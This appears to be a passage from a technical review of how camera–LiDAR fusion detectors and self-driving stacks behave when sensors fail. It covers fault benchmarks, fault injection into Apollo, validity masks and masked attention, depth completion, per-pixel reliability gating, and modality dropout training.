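The two benchmarks that cover the widest range of partial damage both measure robustness in detection by the share of NDS that a detector keeps. *MultiCorrupt* applies ten kinds of damage at three levels of severity to five detectors. Averaged over the levels, BEVFusion keeps 97% of its NDS when camera frames are missing, 87% when 70 to 90% of the LiDAR points are missing at random, and 68% when only 16, 8 or 4 beams remain.

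Removing beams deletes 50 to 88% of the points, a smaller share than random thinning does, yet it harms detection more. This is probably because random thinning leaves a few points on most objects, whereas lost beams can leave none. The number of remaining points is therefore a poor guide to what the detector has lost.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also relate the results to the detectors' designs. TransFusion suffers most from the loss of beams, which fits its LiDAR-based queries. DeepInteraction, which mixes both sensors' features early and with equal importance, does worst overall and loses more than the others when cameras fail. The most robust detector is CMT, whose training included randomly removed sensors (modality dropout). SparseFusion comes second, and the researchers credit its separate branches for LiDAR and cameras. But *MultiCorrupt* doesn't test the complete loss of a sensor.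 SparseFusion scored 0.0 without any LiDAR in a separate test, so good results under partial damage are not evidence that a detector can work without a sensor.

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added faults that affect both sensors at once. It tested six detectors and four road-mapping networks on 16 kinds of damage. In object detection, removing camera views or LiDAR echoes separately had little effect, but removing both together lowered the scores substantially. Each sensor had apparently compensated for the other's missing data, so testing one fault at a time makes the detectors look safer than they are. A high score on complete data also didn't guarantee robustness: Is-Fusion scored best but kept only 62% of its NDS on average under damage, while CMT kept 67% and BEVFusion 55%. Snow harmed the road-mapping networks most, cutting their mAP from 62–74 to 19–24. Like *MultiCorrupt*,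 *MSC-Bench* does not test complete LiDAR loss.

When both sensors are degraded, fusion can be worse than LiDAR alone. At the second-highest of five levels of simulated snow, Zhang and colleagues measured an mAP of 7.0 for BEVFusion-MIT and 11.9 for the LiDAR-only CenterPoint, although BEVFusion-MIT is more than 10 points better on clean data. A camera detector scored 0.0 in the same snow. The useless images probably disturbed the fused map much as missing LiDAR features do.

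### From missed objects to unsafe driving

Tian and colleagues injected sensor faults into Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system that companies use for self-driving services, to find out how the faults affect the driving itself. Unlike the BEV detectors above, Apollo processes camera and LiDAR data with separate networks and then fuses the results.

The testing tool FADE drives a simulated car through each traffic scenario twice, once with the fault and once without. It counts a safety violation only if the fault-free car completed the scenario safely. Violations include collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. For each fault, a genetic algorithm searches for the most harmful settings, such as a LiDAR's misalignment angle. It keeps the settings that bring the car closest to a collision or change its path most, then varies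 and recombines them.

The researchers tested 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults in 100 scenarios each and repeated each test ten times. The table shows the average number of violations for all the LiDAR faults and some of the camera faults.

| LiDAR fault | Violations | Camera fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated sensor | 95.0 | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Shifted sensor | 90.6 | Overexposure | 28.1 |
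| Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 | Covered lens | 25.8 |
| Window covered by rain, snow or mud | 85.8 | Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Crosstalk | 78.6 | Dust on the lens | 1.8 |
| Strong light | 65.7 | Rotated camera | 0.6 |
| Lost beams | 60.8 | Shifted camera | 0.6 |
| Circuit noise | 51.0 | Mist on the lens | 0.2 |

In Apollo, even the least harmful LiDAR fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault, so Apollo also depends mainly on LiDAR, although it fuses at a later stage. The most harmful faults, such as a misaligned sensor, put correct distances in the wrong place. Lost beams and strong light, which mainly remove returns, were somewhat less harmful, but a covered LiDAR window was almost as harmful as misalignment.

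These numbers are how often the search found settings that led to a violation, not how often accidents happen. For a rotated LiDAR, it found such settings in about 95 of 100 scenarios. Tian and colleagues found considerably fewer violations when they chose the settings at random. They didn't grade the violations by severity, so a blocked lane counts as much as a collision.

They then checked some of the results on a real car running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered the camera lens with paper or scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the LiDAR by hand, and shone a strong flashlight at both sensors. For each fault, they repeatedly selected ten scenarios that had ended in a violation in the simulator. On average, the real car reproduced 60% of the violations with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with a rotated LiDAR, 80% with a shifted one and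 92% with the flashlight. The simulated violations are therefore mostly realistic, but the rates don't show how often a randomly chosen fault would cause one. They didn't test lost beams on the car, and they didn't test complete LiDAR loss even in the simulator.

### A small car that tolerated dropped frames

One experiment seems to contradict these results. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Matters*, trained networks to steer a one-tenth-scale car around an indoor track marked with pipes. A stereo depth camera supplied colour images and depth maps, and the training data came from a human driving five track layouts in both directions. Their best controller used the simplest form of early fusion, with depth as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue.

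That controller completed five laps without a crash, even though the slow onboard computer dropped about 7 of the 30 frames per second. It also kept driving when the researchers added strong random noise to its input. Three other controllers that combined colour and depth had completed the laps without noise, but all three crashed at the lowest noise level.

The task was much easier than detecting objects in traffic. The network produced only a steering angle, and the car never exceeded 0.9 metres per second. It moved 3 centimetres between frames, so the view hardly changed across a missing frame. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between frames if its LiDAR delivers ten frames per second. The controller also had a memory covering 16 frames, which the BEVFusion detector described earlier lacks.

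The computer dropped whole frames, so colour and depth disappeared together. The experiment therefore did not test what the controller does when the depth channel is empty but the colour images continue. The closest evidence is that the controllers trained on colour images alone all failed to complete the laps. The car tolerated short gaps in its data, but Clement and colleagues conclude that it needed depth to drive.

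In their tests, the controller with the smallest steering error on recorded data crashed on the track, while the successful one had a larger error. A detector's mAP after a fault may be an equally poor guide to how well the car would drive.

### What synthetic faults leave out

Nearly all of these scores come from running detectors on good recordings that software has corrupted to simulate faults. This makes the tests repeatable and allows every detector to be tested on the same fault in the same scene. But real faults differ from the simulated ones in ways that could change the results.

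In real rain, water on the lens, a wet road, poor light and the sensor's own filtering affect the data together and change over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated weather doesn't reproduce these interactions. Independent random losses are also often unrealistic, because a loose power cable or heavy snow may disable several sensors for minutes.

The benchmarks also don't measure how often faults occur. Yu and colleagues describe such faults as rare but damage every frame of the test set, then average the results over the fault types. A detector's average can therefore improve because it handles a very rare fault better.

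Tests that delete the LiDAR data from every frame also do not capture the transition when the sensor fails. Essl and colleagues follow the common practice of merging ten earlier LiDAR sweeps with the current one. If the LiDAR stopped during a drive, the older sweeps would drop out of the input one by one. At the nuScenes rate of 20 sweeps per second, the detector would receive increasingly outdated points for about half a second before the LiDAR input became empty, the condition that produces a score of 0.0.

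## Validity masks and filled-in depth

A fusion network that receives a zero for a missing distance cannot distinguish it from a measurement unless engineers supply that information separately. They can do this with a validity mask, which lets the network exclude missing values from its calculations. Alternatively, they can fill the gaps with estimated distances before the network receives the depth map. Filling can erase the distinction between measurements and estimates, which a mask preserves, but in at least one careful experiment the network performed better without that distinction.

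### Leaving missing values out of a convolution

A window of nine depth pixels might contain two measurements, 20 and 22 metres, and seven zeros for missing returns. An ordinary averaging filter divides the sum by nine, which gives 42 / 9 = 4.7 metres, where there is nothing. A filter that divides by the number of real measurements gives 42 / 2 = 21 metres.

Uhrig, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Sparsity Invariant CNNs*, built this correction into a convolutional layer. For each window, the layer computes

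y = Σ oᵢxᵢwᵢ / (Σ oᵢ + ε) + b

where xᵢ is the depth at pixel i, oᵢ its mask value (1 for a measurement, 0 for a gap), wᵢ a learned weight and b a learned offset. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The layer also produces a new mask for the next layer, in which a pixel is valid if its window contained at least one valid pixel. If the window contained none, y is just b, and the new mask marks it invalid.

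An ordinary network that simply receives the mask as an extra input channel has to learn to handle many different patterns of gaps. A 3 by 3 window has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and an 11 by 11 window, the size in the first layer of Uhrig's network, has 2¹²¹. Uhrig and colleagues trained three small networks to complete depth maps of computer-generated streets, then tested them on real LiDAR data from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. The masked network had a mean error of 0.72 to 0.73 metres, regardless of the share of pixels present in its training data. The ordinary network's mean error was 8 to 16 metres without the mask and 14 to 17 metres with the mask as an extra channel.

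With models developed for KITTI itself, the differences were much smaller. The mean error was 0.54 metres with masked convolutions and 0.62 for both ordinary networks, although the extra channel did reduce the number of large errors. *Sparse and noisy LiDAR completion with RGB guidance and uncertainty* (2019) also reports that adding a mask to the input of ordinary convolutions had no effect on accuracy. An ordinary network can apparently learn to handle gaps that resemble those in its training data. Masked convolutions are most useful when the gaps differ from those in training, as they do when a LiDAR loses beams.

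### From a yes-or-no mask to confidence

One weakness of Uhrig's formula is that it divides by the number of valid pixels instead of the sum of their weights, so the result depends on which pixels have measurements. Suppose a flat wall stands 20 metres away and the window contains two measurements. If both have weight 1, the output is 20 metres. If their weights are 2 and 1, the output is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 metres.

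The mask also fills up quickly. If a random 5% of pixels have measurements, an 11 by 11 window contains six measured pixels on average, and only about 0.2% of windows contain none. After a single layer, the mask therefore marks nearly the whole image as valid and no longer distinguishes well-measured areas from poorly measured ones.

Eldesokey, Felsberg and Khan (2018), in *Confidence Propagation through CNNs for Guided Sparse Depth Regression*, replaced the mask with a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1:

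y = Σ cᵢxᵢwᵢ / (Σ cᵢwᵢ + ε) + b

c′ = (Σ cᵢwᵢ + ε) / Σ wᵢ

Here c′ is the confidence that the layer passes on, and the weights cannot be negative. The wall's calculated depth is now 60 / 3 = 20 metres. In the nine-pixel window with equal weights, the confidence is 2/9, or 0.22, whereas Uhrig's mask would be 1. Eldesokey and colleagues credit the underlying idea, normalised convolution, to Knutsson and Westin, whose work in signal processing came well before deep learning.

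This confidence mostly measures how much data there was, and much less whether it was right. The network starts with a confidence of 1 for every return, including a false one from a mirror. Neither formula includes object boundaries. If the two measurements are 20 metres for a car and 60 metres for the building behind it, equal weights give 40 metres, which puts a surface in the empty space between them.

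### Newer networks with masks

*EfficientPENet* (Lopez, Ferdaus and colleagues, 2026) still uses Uhrig's layer, in the LiDAR branch of a fast depth-completion network meant for inspecting sewers. On KITTI, the network takes 20.5 milliseconds per frame. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, is 632 millimetres, against 685 for the much slower BP-Net, but its mean error is worse, at 320 millimetres against 194. The paper doesn't report what the masked layer contributes. The image branch also processes the sparse depth map with ordinary convolutions, so the zeros still enter the network there.

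*Mask-aware inference with State-Space Models* (Mas, Morros and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It adapts Mamba, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches and carries information from each patch to the next, so one corrupted patch can affect the rest. The adapted version fills gaps in a partly valid patch with the mean of its valid pixels and substitutes a learned marker for any patch that has none. On KITTI, without camera images, this reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.80 to 1.38 metres and increased the network's size only from 7.2 to 7.3 million parameters. The choice of marker made little difference. Using zeros instead gave an error of 1.42 metres, and using the average of the valid patches gave 1.40. Apparently, a network can learn to recognise almost any placeholder as long as it is used consistently.

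Mas and colleagues also specify that when a network joins two feature maps, the mask should mark the result as valid only where both inputs were valid. This rule is safe for depth alone, but it would be a poor choice for joining camera and LiDAR maps, because it would discard good camera features in every cell without LiDAR data. For sums, Uhrig and colleagues suggest averaging only the inputs that are present. Similarly, if a whole sensor is missing, the fusion step used by Essl and colleagues passes on the other sensor's map unchanged.

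### Masks in attention

Many newer detectors combine features by attention. They split the input into tokens, feature vectors that each represent, for example, an image patch or a group of LiDAR points. To update a token, the network computes a score sⱼ for every token j that it can draw on. It converts the scores into weights with the softmax function,

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

and adds up the tokens' contents in these proportions.

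A missing token that is set to zero still receives attention weight, because its score is then typically 0 and exp(0) is 1. Suppose two camera tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and eight empty LiDAR tokens have scores of 0. The empty tokens together receive 44% of the weight, which dilutes the camera features by almost half. The usual remedy is to add minus infinity to the score of every missing token, which makes its weight exactly zero. The camera tokens then receive 73% and 27% of the weight.

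Setting the attention scores of missing tokens to minus infinity doesn't work when every token is missing. This happens when camera tokens attend only to LiDAR tokens and the LiDAR fails. All the exponentials are then zero, so the softmax divides zero by zero and returns NaN. If the mask uses a very large negative number instead of minus infinity, the scores are all equal, and the network averages the placeholders as though they were data.

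PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, originally produced NaN here, on the argument that users could discard the affected rows. But the NaNs came back during training, when the software computed how to adjust the weights. PyTorch's code change *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)* therefore makes the output zero. This is a sensible default, but it removes an obvious sign of failure, and later layers may treat the zero as an ordinary feature. The sample code in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* documentation still uses the ordinary softmax, so engineers would do well to test the all-missing case in the version they deploy.

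The same documentation warns of a simpler mistake, which is to confuse two opposite mask conventions. In this function, "true" means that a token takes part in attention, whereas in PyTorch's MultiheadAttention it means that the token is left out. Using the wrong convention excludes all the valid measurements from attention and includes the missing ones.

NaNs can also appear when only some tokens are missing, if the software masks the updates to those tokens as well as their influence on others. *Moonstone* (2026), a model for images of the Moon's surface, avoids this by masking only their influence. The missing tokens still receive finite updates from the valid ones, but the software discards these updates. This works as long as at least one token is valid.

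### Filling the gaps

Depth completion estimates a distance for every pixel, usually from sparse depth measurements and a camera image. Recent systems do this well. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) trained a model called LingBot-Depth on public datasets and 3 million purpose-made pairs of colour and depth images. The model learns by filling in the gaps that real depth cameras leave. According to *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), these gaps cluster on shiny, transparent and textureless surfaces, and the completed maps are more precise and more complete than those of leading depth cameras. *Any to Full* (2026) builds on a network that estimates depth from a single image. It had the best average rank in a comparison across several patterns of missing depth, on datasets it had not been trained on, including KITTI.

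However, good average accuracy is weak evidence that a network correctly fills the gaps that matter most for driving. To build KITTI's reference depth, Uhrig and colleagues kept LiDAR points only where a stereo reconstruction roughly agreed with them. They note that LiDAR and stereo rarely agree on reflective and transparent surfaces, so the reference omits most pixels there. A network could fill in a shiny car door or a glass bus shelter completely wrongly with little effect on its KITTI score.

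### A robot arm that learned to ignore its depth camera

In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) separated the effects of noisy and missing depth. They used a simulated robot arm that picks up and stacks cubes, not a vehicle, but their test of masks and filling is unusually thorough.

Rasool and colleagues measured a real stereo camera on a robot's wrist over 706 recorded episodes. At the simulated arm's working distance, their model of this camera has 0.19 millimetres of noise and gives no depth at 16.4% of pixels. They then added noise and holes separately to perfect simulated depth. The control network, a standard design called ACT, received colour images, depth and a validity mask from two cameras. It used one of three image encoders: ResNet-18, trained from scratch; DINOv2, pretrained on ordinary images; or MoGe-2, pretrained to recover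 geometry. They trained every configuration with eight random seeds and tested each seed in 200 episodes.

They used two measures, both in percentage points and averaged over the seeds:

benefit = success with depth − success of a colour-only network

reliance = success with depth − success of the same network with its depth blanked

Blanking gives the network an unfamiliar input, which may itself cause failures. Scene reliance was therefore also measured by swapping in depth from a different scene.

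| | ResNet-18, picking | DINOv2, picking | MoGe-2, picking | ResNet-18, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with colour only | 47.9% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 43.9% |
| Benefit, noise but no holes | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 | +19.3 |
| Benefit, noise and holes | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +6.4 |
| Scene reliance, noise but no holes | 8.1 | 29.8 | 33.2 | 14.5 |
| Scene reliance, noise and holes | 1.9 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

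Complete depth helped, and noise hardly mattered. At 20 times the camera's real noise, the benefit in the picking task was still 11.0, 7.3 and 5.6 points for the three encoders. Holes in about 16% of the wrist image removed any detectable benefit. Far smaller gaps changed what the networks learned, with scene reliance falling by half at hole rates of 0.9%, 1.9% and 6.1%, although these figures are quite uncertain because they come from only eight seeds.

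Part of the benefit may not come from depth. In the stacking task, a network that received one constant distance for the whole image beat the colour-only network by 9.1 points, perhaps because of its extra layers. The comparison between depth with and without holes avoids this problem because both networks have those layers.

To find out why holes were so harmful, Rasool and colleagues left them empty or filled them from the nearest valid pixel, each with either a true validity mask or one that marked every pixel valid. The picking results are in the order ResNet-18, DINOv2, MoGe-2. The reliance figures for filled holes marked valid are derived from the averages in the study.

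| Holes | Mask | Benefit | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | True | −1.3, +1.8, +0.3 | 4.7, 2.7, 17.9 |
| Filled | True | None detectable | 5.3, 4.4, 23.2 |
| Empty | All valid | None detectable | 16.0, 22.9, 56.6 |
| Filled | All valid | +7.1, +7.4, +10.6 | About 40, 34, 53 |
| No holes | All valid | +9.9, +9.9, +10.0 | 40.4, 34.9, 51.8 |

Filling the holes did not help while the mask still marked them as invalid. Marking empty holes as valid made the networks use the depth, but a sixth of the wrist image then showed a surface at zero distance. Most of the benefit returned only when the holes were filled with plausible values and the mask marked them as valid. The researchers conclude that a network learns to disregard depth when the mask marks every training frame as incomplete, though they didn't examine the network's internal workings.

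Networks trained on complete depth lost 3.6, 6.4 and 10.1 points when holes appeared at deployment at a rate of just 0.5%. At the camera's real hole rate, the DINOv2 network did 14.2 points worse than one that never used depth, and the MoGe-2 network did 27.1 points worse. The 4.1-point drop for ResNet-18 could be due to chance. For networks trained with holes, removing the holes at deployment did not reliably improve performance.

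### What carries over to driving

The robot's hole rates clearly don't carry over to driving. A LiDAR depth map in a driving dataset is usually at least 95% empty, yet fusion detectors depend on LiDAR so heavily that many score practically nothing without it. A few percent of missing pixels therefore doesn't always teach a network to ignore depth. The robot could often succeed from colour alone, whereas a driving detector without LiDAR has to estimate distances. The BEV detectors described earlier also receive points instead of a depth image with a mask.

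The advice to value coverage over precision is also doubtful for autonomous driving. The simulated noise was independent from pixel to pixel, so it tended to average out. In the tests of the Apollo driving system, some of the most harmful LiDAR faults shifted or rotated the entire point cloud, which averaging cannot correct.

The driving evidence is much more consistent with the damage from holes that appear only at deployment. BEVFusion, trained on complete data, does worse without LiDAR than a camera-only detector, just as the MoGe-2 network did worse than its colour-only counterpart. Both networks had learned to rely on an input that then changed.

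The finding about masks could carry over to driving networks that take a depth image, but nobody has shown this. Rasool and colleagues supplied the mask as an extra channel to a small convolutional network, an arrangement that Uhrig and colleagues had found inadequate. They didn't test masked convolutions, which might have made the false mask unnecessary. Their holes were also random squares that changed in every frame. Guo and colleagues point out that solid-state LiDARs, which have no spinning parts, systematically leave gaps on surfaces that reflect little light. In driving, holes are therefore more likely to cover a whole dark object than to be scattered evenly over the scene. Rasool and colleagues also tried a more realistic placement and found no clear difference, but they used a hole rate at which their networks already made no use of depth.

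### Filled depth can hide a car

If a black car 30 metres ahead returns no LiDAR pulses, filling the gap from the nearest valid pixels copies the road's distance into the lower part and the background's distance into the upper part, so the completed map shows open road where the car is. Where the gap covers an empty stretch of road, the same method can extend the side of a parked van across the lane, creating a false obstacle. A better completion network would use the camera image and might recover the car, but it would infer the distance from that image, with the same risk of confident error as any other camera estimate. If the map marks all these filled values as valid, the planner has no basis for treating them more cautiously than measured ones.

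Rasool and colleagues recognise that filling can put invented depth on the object to be grasped, and they advise keeping the original mask for preprocessing. A car should also use the mask after preprocessing. If tests show that it improves detection, the perception network could receive filled depth marked as valid, while a separate safety check receives the original measurements and mask. The car could then slow down in response to filled values but would need real measurements to confirm that the road is clear.

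A black car 1.8 metres wide at 30 metres spans 3.4 degrees, so a LiDAR that measures every 0.2 degrees should normally record about 17 points in each row across it. If none of the pulses return, the filled map still contains plausible distances there, while the true mask shows 17 pulses and no returns. The missing returns show that no measurement has confirmed free space, but they don't prove that a car is present, because a wet road can produce the same gap. Distinguishing the 17 lost returns from the many pixels at which no beam pointed also requires the sensor's scan pattern.

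Even the true mask cannot expose a false return. For that, the software needs some estimate of whether each measurement is reliable.

### A gate for each pixel

*Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) describes such a gate, built for a small indoor robot. The robot's depth camera produces holes and false distances on polished floors and glass. These become phantom obstacles in the costmap, the grid that marks where the robot can drive.

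The software first discards any distance outside the range from 0.17 to 10.0 metres. A small network then gives each remaining pixel a reliability R between 0 and 1, based on the colour image, the depth and the change in depth since the previous frame. Tsai trained it to reproduce

R = exp(−|D − D*| / σ)

where D is the measured depth, D* a reference from several aligned frames, and σ the normal error of the camera at that distance. The gate rejects pixels with R below 0.3, which corresponds to an error of about 1.2σ. By Tsai's formula for σ, that is 2.2 centimetres at 2 metres and 12.5 at 5 metres.

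Accepted pixels update the probability p that their cell is occupied:

e = 0.5 + R × (z − 0.5)

p_new = 0.85 × p_old + 0.15 × (average of e)

Here z is 1 if the measurement indicates an obstacle and 0 if it indicates free space. If a cell has no accepted pixels, p does not change. A rejected measurement therefore neither adds an obstacle nor clears one. The planner treats cells that are still unknown as impassable. When more than 40% of pixels are unreliable, the robot also reduces its top speed from 0.50 to 0.15 metres per second.

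Tsai compared this gate with raw depth, a strict filter on the camera's own confidence, and two depth-completion networks, TDCNet and HDCNet. These are the results under severe glare:

| Method | Free cells shown as free | Obstacle cells shown as free | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw depth | 51.5% | 1.2% | 28.6% |
| Strict confidence filter | 41.0% | 0.8% | 55.1% |
| TDCNet | 82.5% | 8.4% | 72.0% |
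| HDCNet | 86.0% | 6.5% | 81.5% |
| Tsai's gate | 89.7% | 1.8% | 91.4% |

The robot succeeded far more often with depth completion than with raw depth, but completion also turned five to seven times as many obstacle cells into free space. Tsai attributes this partly to smoothing, which can erase thin obstacles. The gate prevented most of that error, and collisions fell from 14 in 98 trials with raw depth to 1 in 105 with the gate. The robot finished 80.0% of trials at a threshold of 0.2 and 82.5% at 0.4.

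The formulas let weak evidence mark a cell as free more easily than as occupied. The costmap shows a cell as occupied once p exceeds 0.7 and as free once p falls below 0.5. A pixel with R = 0.35 passes the gate, but repeated obstacle measurements at that reliability can raise p only to 0.675, which is too low to mark the cell as occupied. A single free-space measurement of the same reliability would lower p from a neutral 0.5 to 0.47 and mark the cell as free. A designer worried about collisions would probably want weak evidence to mark a cell as occupied more easily than as free.

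Keeping the earlier state is also safe only while the scene stays the same. If glare blinds the camera just after it has detected that a cell is free, the cell stays marked as free when a person steps into it. Tsai tested a slow robot among fixed reflective surfaces, where this rarely matters. A car at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second, so it would need a time limit after which a free cell becomes unknown again. The car also couldn't treat every unknown cell as impassable, because even a working LiDAR may receive no echo from the road surface beyond a few dozen metres.

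## Training a network to work without one sensor

The fusion networks that score zero without LiDAR have usually never received an empty point cloud in training. Modality dropout addresses this by removing a whole sensor from randomly chosen training samples, and nearly every detector designed for sensor loss uses it or a similar method. How well it works varies a lot, and much of the variation seems to depend on how good the camera part of the network is before fusion training begins.

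### Modality dropout

For each training sample, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Load the images, the point cloud and the labelled boxes.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If it is below 0.25, replace the point cloud with an empty one. If it is between 0.25 and 0.5, replace the images with zeros. Otherwise change nothing.
4. Run the network, compare its detections with the full set of labels, and adjust the weights.

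In *Cross Modal Transformer*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained their detector, CMT, on a mix of samples in which, on average, half are complete, a quarter have no LiDAR and a quarter have no cameras. CMT is the most robust detector in the *MultiCorrupt* benchmark. Wang, Caesar and colleagues, in *UniBEV*, and Zhang and colleagues use the same proportions.

The stage at which training removes a sensor's data also matters. Zhang and colleagues empty the raw point cloud, while Wang and colleagues delete one sensor's finished BEV map. If a camera branch takes depth hints from LiDAR, those hints remain in the camera map after the LiDAR map is deleted. Only emptying the point cloud removes them as well, which exposes the camera branch's dependence on LiDAR during training.

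Dropout counteracts modality dominance. In the simple classifier described earlier, the factor that drives the camera weights shrank from 0.5 to 0.02 once the LiDAR features alone gave the right answer. In a sample without LiDAR, it goes back to about 0.5. Over the standard mix, it averages 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.135, nearly seven times its value on complete data. (The samples without cameras add nothing, because their camera features are zero.)

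The drawback is that one set of weights now has to suit three kinds of input. In the earlier BEV cell example, changing the offset from −3 to −0.3 let the camera evidence for a car through, with an output of 0.4. But the new offset also lets through weak LiDAR evidence, such as a bush whose LiDAR features add up to 1.5. The output for the bush rises from 0 to 1.2, so later layers have to learn that an output of 1.2 can mean a bush and 0.4 a car.

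Zhang and colleagues trained BEVFusion-MIT with sensor dropout as its only protection. Its mAP without LiDAR rose from 0.0 to 12.1, still far below the 32.6 of a camera-only detector, and its score on complete data fell from 66.9 to 56.1. The score also fell from 41.2 to 18.1 with four LiDAR beams, and from 56.2 to 44.1 without cameras, even though a quarter of the training samples had no camera input.

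That last result suggests something went wrong in training, and other groups had more success. Yan and colleagues trained the same detector with dropout and report about 68 on complete data, 63 without cameras and 32 without LiDAR. Wang and colleagues got 58.7, 49.1 and 22.6 from a BEVFusion detector in the same three conditions, but they trained all their models without the usual data augmentation, and leaving it out lowers every score. Dropout alone can apparently bring BEVFusion without LiDAR close to the accuracy of a camera-only detector, without much harm to its normal accuracy, but not reliably.

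### How often to remove a sensor

Zhang and colleagues varied the dropout rates used to train Grace-BEV, their protected version of BEVFusion-MIT. They kept half of the training samples complete and removed either the LiDAR or the camera input from the rest, in varying proportions. When trained with no LiDAR-free samples, the detector scored 5.2 under LiDAR loss. The score rose to 22.1 with 10% LiDAR-free samples and to 32.8 with 25%, but higher rates brought no further gain.

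Wang and colleagues found an even steeper initial gain from camera-only training samples. With camera input alone, UniBEV scored 3.0 when it had trained on no such samples, 33.2 when they made up 12.5% of the training samples, and 36.0 when they made up half. A modest share of camera-only samples therefore provides most of the benefit.

A network needs this special training much less to work from LiDAR alone. UniBEV scored 45.5 with only LiDAR input, even though it never trained on LiDAR-only samples. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary training on complete data already teaches the network to use LiDAR.

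Applying all the dropout to LiDAR would still be a mistake. When Zhang and colleagues did this, Grace-BEV scored only 34.8 without cameras, 21 points below the unprotected BEVFusion-MIT. It scored 67.5 on complete data, almost as high as with balanced dropout, so the usual benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

### Training the camera path first

The 5.2 is surprising, because Grace-BEV's camera path had already learned to detect objects by itself. Zhang and colleagues train the detector in three phases:

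- **Phase 1:** The camera path starts from a pretrained camera-only detector and trains for one more epoch (a pass through the training data) without LiDAR.
- **Phase 2:** The image and LiDAR networks stay frozen while the new fusion parts, a learned router and a gate, train for three epochs with dropout.
- **Phase 3:** All parts train together for three more epochs, still with dropout. The learning rate is a hundredth of that in Phase 2, so the weights barely move.

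The researchers then left out or changed individual phases:

| Training | Complete data | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| Phase 2 without freezing | 65.6 | 24.7 | 57.4 |
| No Phase 2 | 65.1 | 21.4 | 56.8 |
| Phase 1 from scratch | 64.2 | 17.6 | 55.1 |
| Everything trained together | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| No Phase 1 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 21.8 |

Removing the pretrained camera detector lowered Grace-BEV's score by 4 points on complete data and by 15 without LiDAR. The likely reason is that the fusion layers can learn to use camera features only if these already contain information about objects. If both start untrained, LiDAR dominates the training. Freezing the pretrained camera weights helps because untrained fusion layers produce large, poorly directed corrections that would damage the camera features. Even with a good camera path, the fusion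 layers need training samples without LiDAR, which is why the version trained without them scored only 5.2.

The two lowest rows probably exaggerate the effect. A score of 23.4 on complete data means the network had not finished learning, and the full schedule is only seven epochs. CMT trained end to end for 20 epochs and UniBEV for 36, and both work well without LiDAR. But UniBEV's image layers started from a pretrained camera detector, so it had some of the same advantage.

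SB-BEVFusion, by Essl and colleagues, averages the two BEV maps when both sensors work and passes on the remaining one when a sensor fails. The researchers trained it on three versions of every sample: complete, LiDAR only and cameras only, rather than dropping sensors at random. After three epochs, the detector scored 67.4 on complete data. Without cameras it scored 64.5, 8 points more than their ordinary BEVFusion, but without LiDAR it scored only 20.0.

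Essl and colleagues froze an image network taken from an ordinary BEVFusion, so it had been trained together with LiDAR. Grace-BEV's image network was also frozen during Phase 2, but it came from a camera-only detector. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Designs that keep the sensors separable

Concatenation always needs something in the place of the missing features, usually zeros. Several detectors avoid this.

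CMT turns the images and the LiDAR grid into tokens without building a camera BEV map, and adds to each token an encoding of its possible position in 3D space. For an image token, this encoding comes from a series of points along the camera ray, and for a LiDAR token, from the position of its grid cell. Object queries, which also start from 3D positions, then attend to all the tokens together. If the LiDAR fails, the queries attend only to the image tokens.

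This design needed the right training to work without LiDAR. After ordinary training, CMT scored 69.1 on complete data and 0.0 without LiDAR. When Yan and colleagues trained it with dropout, it scored 70.3 on complete data and 38.3 without LiDAR. Its score without cameras also rose, from 48.7 to 61.7.

UniBEV keeps the BEV grid but builds both maps in the same way. Each of its 200 by 200 cells has a learned query, which collects features from the matching places in the images and in the LiDAR map. The network then takes a weighted average for each feature channel:

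y = a_C x_C + a_L x_L, with a_C + a_L = 1

If the LiDAR is missing, the camera weight a_C becomes 1. If the camera has a weight of 0.4 and a feature value of 2, and the LiDAR has a weight of 0.6 and a feature value of 3, the output is 2.6 with both sensors and 2 with cameras alone. Replacing the LiDAR feature with zero and keeping the original weights would give 0.8. The weights are fixed after training and adjusted only when a sensor is missing, so a dirty sensor gets the same weight as a clean one.

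In tests by Wang and colleagues, UniBEV scored 35.0 without LiDAR, compared with 25.9 for MetaBEV, which fuses BEV maps by attention, and 22.6 for BEVFusion. All three were trained with dropout. Averaging explains very little of UniBEV's lead, since it still scored 34.4 with concatenation. Wang and colleagues credit the better alignment of the two maps. Part of the lead may simply come from UniBEV's better camera branch, which scores 36.9 when trained alone, while a camera detector with the kind of lifting step that BEVFusion uses scores 28.1.

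Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*, changed how a CMT-type detector trains. Their detector, MEFormer, runs the same decoder three times on each sample, with both sensors, with LiDAR only and with cameras only, and adds up the three losses:

L = L_LC + L_L + L_C

Every sample therefore trains the camera path, instead of one in four. Training takes more computation, but a single pass is enough at run time. The change raised the score on complete data from 70.3 to 71.3, and another module that combines the boxes from all three passes raised it to 71.5. Without LiDAR, MEFormer scored 42.5.

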